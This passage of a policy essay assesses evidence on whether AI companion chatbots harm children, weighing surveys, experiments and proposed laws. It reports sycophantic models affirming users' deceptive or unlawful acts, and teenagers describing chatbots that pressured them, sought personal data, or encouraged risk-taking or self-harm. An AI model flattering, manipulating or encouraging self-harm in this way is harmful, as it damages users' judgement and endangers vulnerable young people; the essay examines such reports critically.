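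One of their signs of mystery, that a chatbot often gives different answers to the same question, is fairly ordinary. As Murray and colleagues point out, most models include some randomness in how they respond. A company can also measure a model without understanding it completely. If it asks the chatbot a troubled teenager's question 10,000 times and gets no dangerous answer, it can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. But if teenagers ask such questions a million times a day, that rate still allows up to about 300 dangerous answers daily. A test with single questions also doesn't imitate real conversations, which can go on for weeks.

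Haidt and Rausch illustrate how strange the present situation is by asking readers to imagine that intelligent, seemingly friendly aliens landed tomorrow. Would we send our children off to play with them, or let teenagers fall in love with them? Most people would say no without first needing evidence of harm. The comparison supports caution towards an agent that talks fluently, whose inner workings we do not understand, and whose friendliness may not last.

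The comparison with aliens doesn't support the same rule for every use of a chatbot. A parent who kept the aliens away from a toddler might still let a 15-year-old ask one to check her French homework with an adult in the room. Chatbots are also more familiar than the aliens, because people built them from human writing, can test them repeatedly and can change them when they fail. But the comparison may understate the danger of chatbots in one respect, since we know that companies want to earn money from the children who use them, while the aliens' motives would be unknown.

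### Whether chatbots replace friends

The essay's boldest claim is that we "can be confident" that chatbots "will replace — not augment" the human relationships children need. In August, Haidt and Rausch had left that question open. They do not explain what made them confident three months later, and in an endnote they call the research "still very sparse".

They do argue that a companion can imitate a friend but cannot be one, because it has no feelings, morals or shame. Even if that is true, it doesn't follow that a child who talks to a companion will give up her friends. A diary can't be a friend either, and plenty of children who keep one also have friends. A companion, unlike a diary, answers back and might compete with friends for that reason, but whether it does is a question for research.

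The endnote relies mostly on one study, *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 1,131 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All had used Character.AI for over a month and had talked with at least three of its characters. Each person's well-being score came from six questions about life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, support and belonging.

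The researchers identified companionship use in three ways: from people's main reason for using the chatbots, from how they described the relationship, and from conversations that about 240 of them donated. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason, but 51.1% described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner".

In the survey data, people who used the chatbots more heavily reported higher well-being. But among people with equally heavy use, those who used the chatbots for companionship scored lower, whichever of the three measures the researchers used. For people who gave companionship as their main reason, the gap was about as large as the one between single people and people in a relationship in the same analysis.

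As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, a survey taken at one point in time can't show that the chatbots caused the gap. Everyone in the sample was an adult, so the study provides indirect evidence about 13-year-olds and almost none about toddlers with talking toy bears.

Haidt and Rausch add that the link is concentrated among people with few close friends and relatives, heavy users, and those who tell the chatbot a lot about themselves. This accurately described the study's first version, but in the version revised in May 2026, the number of close ties made no meaningful difference to the link between companionship use and well-being. The other two patterns appeared only when the researchers went by people's stated main reason for using the chatbot. Heavy use in general was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among people with few close ties. Stanford University's *AI companions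 may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026), which announces the study's publication in a journal, still describes the opposite pattern. The endnote's warning about isolated users therefore has less support than it appeared to have in 2025, although nothing in the revised study suggests that companions make up for a lack of friends.

The endnote also includes evidence on the other side. Several short studies found that chatbots reduced loneliness, and a few people reported fewer symptoms of depression or less suicidal thinking. Haidt and Rausch respond that researchers usually compared the chatbot with being alone or with something like watching YouTube, not with human company. They add that most of the studies looked at therapy-style or task-oriented chatbots, not the companion apps that many minors use.

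This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a chatbot is as good as a friend, but it overstates the gap in the research. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), a set of studies in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, found that companion apps eased loneliness about as much as interacting with another person, though the journal version came out after the essay. Children also get more from friends than relief from loneliness. For example, a friend may be annoyed with a child and need an apology.

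Being alone is also sometimes the right comparison. For a boy with nobody to talk to at midnight, a chatbot may replace lying awake or watching videos. Haidt and Rausch note that no study has shown lasting effects of companion use. They mean this as a caution about the benefits, but it applies equally to their confidence that chatbots will replace human relationships.

### What carries over from social media

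Haidt and Rausch present the firms, their incentives and the slowness of regulators as a continuation of what happened with social media. The record of Meta and other firms is evidence for this view.

They also present chatbots as something new, "an even more transformative technology". Social media connects a child to other people, however badly, while a companion replaces them. On Instagram a stranger might make sexual advances to a child, but with a companion the company's own product can do it, which makes it much harder for the company to blame its users. Nobody can predict exactly what a chatbot will say, and toymakers are putting chatbots into toys for three-year-olds, who are too young to be allowed an Instagram account.

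However, the history of social media reveals less about newer dangers. The strongest evidence against social media concerns bullying, sextortion and unwanted advances by other users, which a child alone with a chatbot does not face in the same form. Haidt and Rausch need social media to be similar enough to chatbots to serve as a warning, but many of their reasons for thinking chatbots are worse are differences between the two. The precedent is a good guide to how companies behave under commercial pressure, but not to how a simulated friend affects a six-year-old.

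They don't mention one difference from social media that makes their advice easier to follow. AI companions don't create a collective action trap. A girl who never gets one can still see her friends, because they don't meet one another through their chatbots, so her parents can act without waiting for the rest of the class.

### Presuming harm

The presumption of harm can be reasonable even if harm is unlikely. Let *p* be the chance that companions harm children, *H* the size of the harm if they do, and *B* the benefit if they don't. On average, withholding them is better when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*. If the possible harm is ten times the possible benefit, withholding them is better when *p* exceeds one in eleven, or about 9%. If the harm is twice the benefit, *p* must exceed one in three.

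For most children the benefit of an AI companion is probably small, since they have other toys and other people. The harm could be large and hard to undo if it means years of missed practice at getting along with others. Waiting is easy to reverse, since a teenager can start using a companion at 18 and will have lost little. The companies hold the data on how children use their products and make money from that use, so it seems fair to ask them for the evidence.

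But the benefit is not small for every child. An isolated teenager, or one too ashamed to tell anyone about a problem, may have no better option when they need help. In Maples and colleagues' survey, some students credited Replika with stopping a suicide attempt. If even a few of them were right, and the same is true of some teenagers, withholding companions can also lead to deaths. The usual reply is that such teenagers need a person, which is true, but they may not have one to turn to.

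A broader rule would also prevent more beneficial uses. Murray and colleagues, who are critical of AI toys, cite a study in which a chatbot improved primary school pupils' results in English as a foreign language. A rule against chatbots in general would prohibit such uses, which a rule against companions would allow. The phrase "radically alter childhood" is too vague to settle which uses the presumption covers, and it assumes part of what is in question.

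A more serious problem is that Haidt and Rausch don't say what would count as showing that a companion is safe. They believe that the damage from social media took years to appear, so it would also take years to show that companions do no such damage, and some children would have to use them in the meantime. Medical researchers deal with this problem by testing a drug on adults first and then, under supervision, on small groups of children. Haidt and Rausch propose nothing similar, and if Haidt is right that the friendship itself is the problem, making the content safer would not make a companion safe. Unless there is some way to show that a companion is safe, the presumption against them amounts to a permanent ban.

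That matters less to a parent choosing a present than to a legislature. The advice seems sound for a four-year-old's talking bear even if the risk is modest, because the toy is easy to do without, at least one has failed badly, and nobody has shown that it does a small child any good. The presumption gives much less clear guidance to the parents of a 16-year-old who uses ChatGPT every day for school, although much of the essay's most troubling evidence involves that chatbot.

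## 2026: testing the argument against studies and critics

In 2026, Rausch made a short addition to the argument about AI, mostly about money. On 8 June, After Babel reprinted a chapter from *The Age of Addiction* by David Courtwright, a historian at the University of North Florida, with an introduction by Haidt and Rausch. Courtwright coined the term "limbic capitalism" for an economic system in which industries exploit the limbic system, the part of the brain that regulates emotion, motivation and memory, to make people consume too much of what the brain finds rewarding. Sugar, liquor and tobacco were early examples. Haidt and Rausch say they "know for certain" that AI will supercharge this system, because companies are competing to earn back the huge sums they owe their investors.

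The chapter's first example is the computerised slot machine. A Las Vegas casino that installed digital machines in 1984 found that they took in twice as much as the old ones. Regular players of digital machines became addicted three to four times as fast as people who gambled in other ways, and about 10% of gamblers accounted for 80 to 90% of the revenue. Many of the younger players were anxious or depressed and wanted to feel nothing for a while, rather than to win big. Some teenagers say they want something similar from a chatbot.

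The comparison explains a company's motive better than it predicts what a chatbot does to a child. A slot machine earns money on every bet, but a companion sold by subscription costs its maker money with every reply. AI companies can also repay investors by selling to businesses that want code written, and those customers don't need to become attached to a chatbot. "For certain" is therefore too strong, even as a claim about companies.

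Haidt made a broader claim on his own in October. Brookings' *Parenting in an AI revolution* (2026), the page for a podcast interview with him, says he sees AI as the largest disrupter of childhood yet. The wording is Brookings' own, but it is close to that of the joint essay of November 2025.

### Flattery and quarrels

McLean worried that teenagers who confide in chatbots would get less practice at settling quarrels. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested something close to this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They compared 11 AI models with people and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often, even when the user described deceiving someone or breaking the law. The 49% is relative, so if people took the user's side in 40 cases out of 100, for example, the models would do so in about 60.

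Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. After a single conversation with a sycophantic AI, people were less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it, and more convinced they were right. They still trusted and preferred the sycophantic models.

This is better evidence than Haidt and Rausch had in 2025. Because it comes from experiments, it shows that the flattery itself changed people's attitudes. Participants also preferred the flattery, which gives companies a reason to keep it, as the argument about engagement predicts. But the researchers measured what people were willing to do, not what they did, and a girl who feels less like apologising tonight may still apologise on Monday. The paper's abstract also doesn't break the results down by age, so we can't tell from it whether a 13-year-old is easier to sway than an adult.

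The experiments also count only against sycophantic chatbots. If sycophancy causes the harm, a company could reduce it by training a more candid model. Haidt would still object, because he opposes the artificial friendship whatever the chatbot says.

### What teenagers report

Evidence from teenagers is easier to find for attachment to chatbots than for quarrels. Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots* describes an analysis of 318 Reddit posts by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. About a quarter of the posts suggested that the writer used Character.AI for emotional or psychological support. Some of the teenagers reported lost sleep, trouble at school and strained relationships.

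The researchers, led by Afsaneh Razi's lab at Drexel, looked for six components of behavioural addiction:

- conflict, or wanting to continue while feeling bad about it
- salience, here a deepening attachment to the bots in place of people
- withdrawal, or feeling sad or anxious without them
- tolerance, or needing more and more use
- relapse after trying to stop
- mood modification, or using the bots to relieve stress or loneliness

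They found all six, though not necessarily in the same teenager.

The researchers chose posts specifically about depending too much on Character.AI, so the posts can describe dependence but can't be used to estimate how common it is among teenagers. Nor do they support the university's headline, which suggests that concern is growing among teenagers in general. They do show that some teenagers tried to quit and failed, and it is hard to describe those teenagers as simply enjoying a hobby that adults dislike.

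A survey is more useful for estimating how many teenagers are affected. Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily* presents a nationally representative survey of 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted by cyberbullying researchers Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin. Among those who had used a chatbot, 85% did so for entertainment, 60.1% for friendship, 49.2% for emotional or mental health support, and more than a third for romantic companionship.

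Nearly a third said that a chatbot had asked for personal information in a way that made them uncomfortable, and about 23% had felt manipulated or pressured. Between 13% and 19% said that a chatbot had encouraged them to do things such as break the law, take risks or hurt themselves. At least one of 13 such experiences was reported by 47.1%. The university describes this figure in one place as a share of users and in another as a share of everyone surveyed. As 60.2% had ever used a chatbot, the figure would equal about 28% of all teenagers surveyed on the first reading, or 78% of users on the second. Hinduja refers to "nearly half of young users", which supports the first reading.

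As with the Instagram survey about unwanted advances, the usual worry that correlation doesn't show causation is smaller here, but nobody checked the conversations. Boys reported every motive and many of the harms more often than girls did, and 13-year-olds reported several harms more often than older teenagers did. The youngest may be in the most danger, or more of them may have misread the questions or given shocking answers for fun.

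Florida Atlantic's figures for companionship are also far higher than those in Robb and Mann's 2025 survey. As a share of all teenagers, they are about 36% for friendship and 30% for emotional support, compared with 9% and 12% in the earlier survey. Behaviour is unlikely to have changed that much so quickly, so the wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap.

### Companions or ordinary chatbots

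The JED Foundation, an American youth mental health organisation, published a survey of middle and high school students in October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who our children talk to at night* (2026), 57% of the students used AI when they felt sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed, but only 12% used it for friendship or companionship. So most students who turn to AI for comfort don't seem to think of it as a friend.

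Australian figures suggest the same. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) cites a report by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, which found that 79% of children aged 10 to 17 had used an AI companion or assistant, but only 8% had used a companion specifically. One in five of the users asked for advice every day on matters such as their feelings, health or problems in life. That is about 16% of all the children, twice the share who had ever used a companion, so at least half of these daily advice-seekers must have used only general chatbots.

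If the danger is emotional offloading, the advice to give children no AI companions does not clearly cover the products where most of it seems to happen.

### Are chatbots making teenagers lonely?

In the JED survey, students who used AI for companionship or while struggling reported more loneliness, anxiety and depression than others. The researchers call this an association, and a hypothetical example shows why it may not mean that AI causes loneliness. Suppose 200 of 1,000 teenagers are lonely for reasons unrelated to AI. Half of them use an AI companion, as do a tenth of the other 800. That makes 180 users, of whom 100 are lonely, and 820 non-users, of whom 100 are lonely. So 56% of users are lonely, compared with 12% of non-users.

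The companions could even be reducing loneliness. If they ended it for 20 of the 100 lonely users, 80 of the 180 users, or 44%, would still be lonely, and companions would again look harmful in a survey. The psychologist Anne Maheux suggested to NPR that the influence may run in both directions, with a chatbot easing distress in the moment but keeping a young person from learning to handle everyday stress.

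Researchers can separate these possibilities by randomly assigning people to stop using AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with 625 active ChatGPT users in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. One group gave up AI assistants for fourteen days and the other for one day. Compared with the one-day group, the fourteen-day group became less lonely (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the fourteen-day group went back to AI (β = −0.16, p = 0.02). The later estimate is larger, but both are too imprecise to show that the difference grew.

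This supports displacement better than the MIT and OpenAI trial, in which everyone used a chatbot. It also suggests a different cause from the one Haidt and Rausch emphasise. Productivity was the most common use of AI for 84.4% of the participants, and some explained that without AI they had asked other people for help. A student who can't ask ChatGPT about an equation may ask her brother, and then they may talk about something else. If displacement works this way, a chatbot can reduce the time people spend together without imitating a friend.

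The trial does not justify confidence that chatbots "will replace" children's relationships. The effect on loneliness was modest, and some of it may come from participants' expectations, as in the social media experiments. Zhao and colleagues recruited people who already used ChatGPT, not children still learning to make friends, and two weeks is too short to show what happens over a childhood. In *AI Companions*, a Stanford report that Haidt's sceptical co-author Jeff Hancock also worked on, Linthicum (2026) describes a technology developing faster than the research on it.

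### The case against bans

Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, accepts that child suicides and other recent cases show a need for regulation. But in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), she objects that legislators are reusing a plan designed for social media, with age checks, content restrictions and bans. She argues that chatbots are very different from social media, that a ban would cut children off from useful tools, and that checking everyone's age inconveniences adults and makes companies collect more personal data.

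Ambrose would instead let parents mark a device as a child's when they set it up. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the mark and block the child from that content. She also wants better parental controls, rules for conversations about suicide, and more research. In *How should we approach chatbots' mental health and privacy concerns?*, Stewart, Saubestre and Gardner (2026) likewise ask lawmakers to protect users' privacy and consider the larger problems offline.

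The privacy objection is a good one against many laws, but it does not apply to Haidt and Rausch's advice to parents, because a mother can decide not to buy a talking toy without showing anyone identification. Ambrose is less persuasive when she tells policymakers not to "scapegoat sycophancy", since Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy changes how people approach a conflict. She also warns against an "addiction" narrative. The Drexel posts make it hard to dismiss the word entirely, although they cannot show that the problem is common enough to justify a law for every child.

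Rausch's response to Ambrose has to be inferred. In August 2025, he and Haidt wrote in After Babel about companies reaching children "without parental knowledge or consent". A device setting that parents must choose to turn on protects only the children whose parents know there is a risk, and Sewell Setzer's parents did not know. Reletter also lists a November 2026 After Babel essay titled *Why Parental Consent Policies for Social Media Do Not Help Families*. Rausch could therefore argue that companies should have to keep children out by default.

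That would answer Ambrose's point about parental controls but not the one about benefits. Hinduja and Patchin note that earlier research found companionship helped isolated young people, and some of the studies discussed above found short-term relief from loneliness. Relief may also come with damage to offline connections, as in the research that Petrova (2026) reports in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*. Rausch's best reply is probably that a lonely child needs human company and that a chatbot could make her less likely to look for it, though this is less persuasive for a child who has nobody to turn to.

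An essay in The Fulcrum proposes a compromise in which chatbots for users under 18 would by default have no human personality, so that nobody could mistake one for a person. A teenager could still get help with French, but the chatbot would not pose as a boyfriend called Marc and tell her it had missed her all day. This deals with general chatbots better than a ban on companions does, and it keeps many of the benefits that Ambrose wants to protect. It would not stop the kind of displacement that Zhao and colleagues found, because a teenager could still ask an impersonal chatbot something she would otherwise have asked her brother.

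Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and attention, goes further than Haidt and Rausch. In *What's Worrying Jonathan Haidt Now?*, he endorses their November essay and tells parents not to let children or teenagers use any chatbot unsupervised, which he compares to letting them talk with a random drunk in a bar. His rule answers the question Haidt and Rausch left open about ChatGPT and homework, and it covers the products that young people seem to use most for comfort. It is also much harder to follow, because someone would have to sit beside a 16-year-old whenever she used a chatbot for school.

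Newport's main reason for listening to Haidt about chatbots is that he thinks Haidt was right about phones. Odgers and other critics would reject that premise. Even if Haidt was right about phones, he could be wrong about chatbots, so readers should still want separate evidence about them.

### What companies and lawmakers have done

Character.AI has come closest to what Haidt and Rausch want. Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026) describes the company's restrictions for users under 18, which included a limit of two hours a day and a ban on open-ended chats. The time limit alone would have achieved little, since it still allowed fourteen hours a week with an artificial friend. The ban prevents this contact, provided the company can tell who is under 18. The platform may close anyway, since the company says in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it will wind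 it down if the bankruptcy sale produces no suitable offer.

OpenAI has changed its product instead of withdrawing it. ChatGPT for Teens, for ages 13 to 17, restricts sexual and violent content and material about self-harm, and it guides students through homework rather than just giving them the answers. In *There's only one way to make AI safe for kids*, Abby McCloskey (2026), who hosted Haidt's Brookings interview, welcomes the restrictions but doubts that they will work, because no law backs the age check and teenagers can use other chatbots. She also fears that a version made for teenagers will reassure parents and thereby increase use. The restrictions address the dangerous advice described in the November essay, but not the fear that a chatbot that avoids harmful content could still take the place of friends.

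The laws are mostly weaker than the companies' own measures. About a dozen American states require companion chatbots to disclose that they are not human, according to Nonalgorithmic. Disclosure would help a child who believed the chatbot was human, but the teenagers in the Drexel study knew it was not and were still attached to it. Cornell researchers Qian Yang, Ned Cooper and Ibrahim Emara argue that disclosure rules, break reminders and referrals to crisis lines operate within a single conversation, while isolation may build up over months in which no conversation looks alarming. They want independent researchers to have access to the companies' data, which would also help test Haidt and Rausch's claims.

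Ambrose counted nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety that state legislators had introduced by August 2026. Virginia's legislature was still studying the subject that month, and JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026) supplemented an earlier report with material on companionship and minors. In Congress, Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz had proposed a bill in April that would let parents set time limits and turn off rewards and notifications. On 10 November, CBN News' *Parents Should Warn Kids About Robot 'Stranger Danger' After Chatbot Suicide Coaching* (2026) reported that children's advocates were still hoping for a federal law. Neither the state disclosure rules nor the Cruz and Schatz bill, as Ambrose describes it, would meet the presumption of harm, which requires a company to show that a companion is safe before children can use it.
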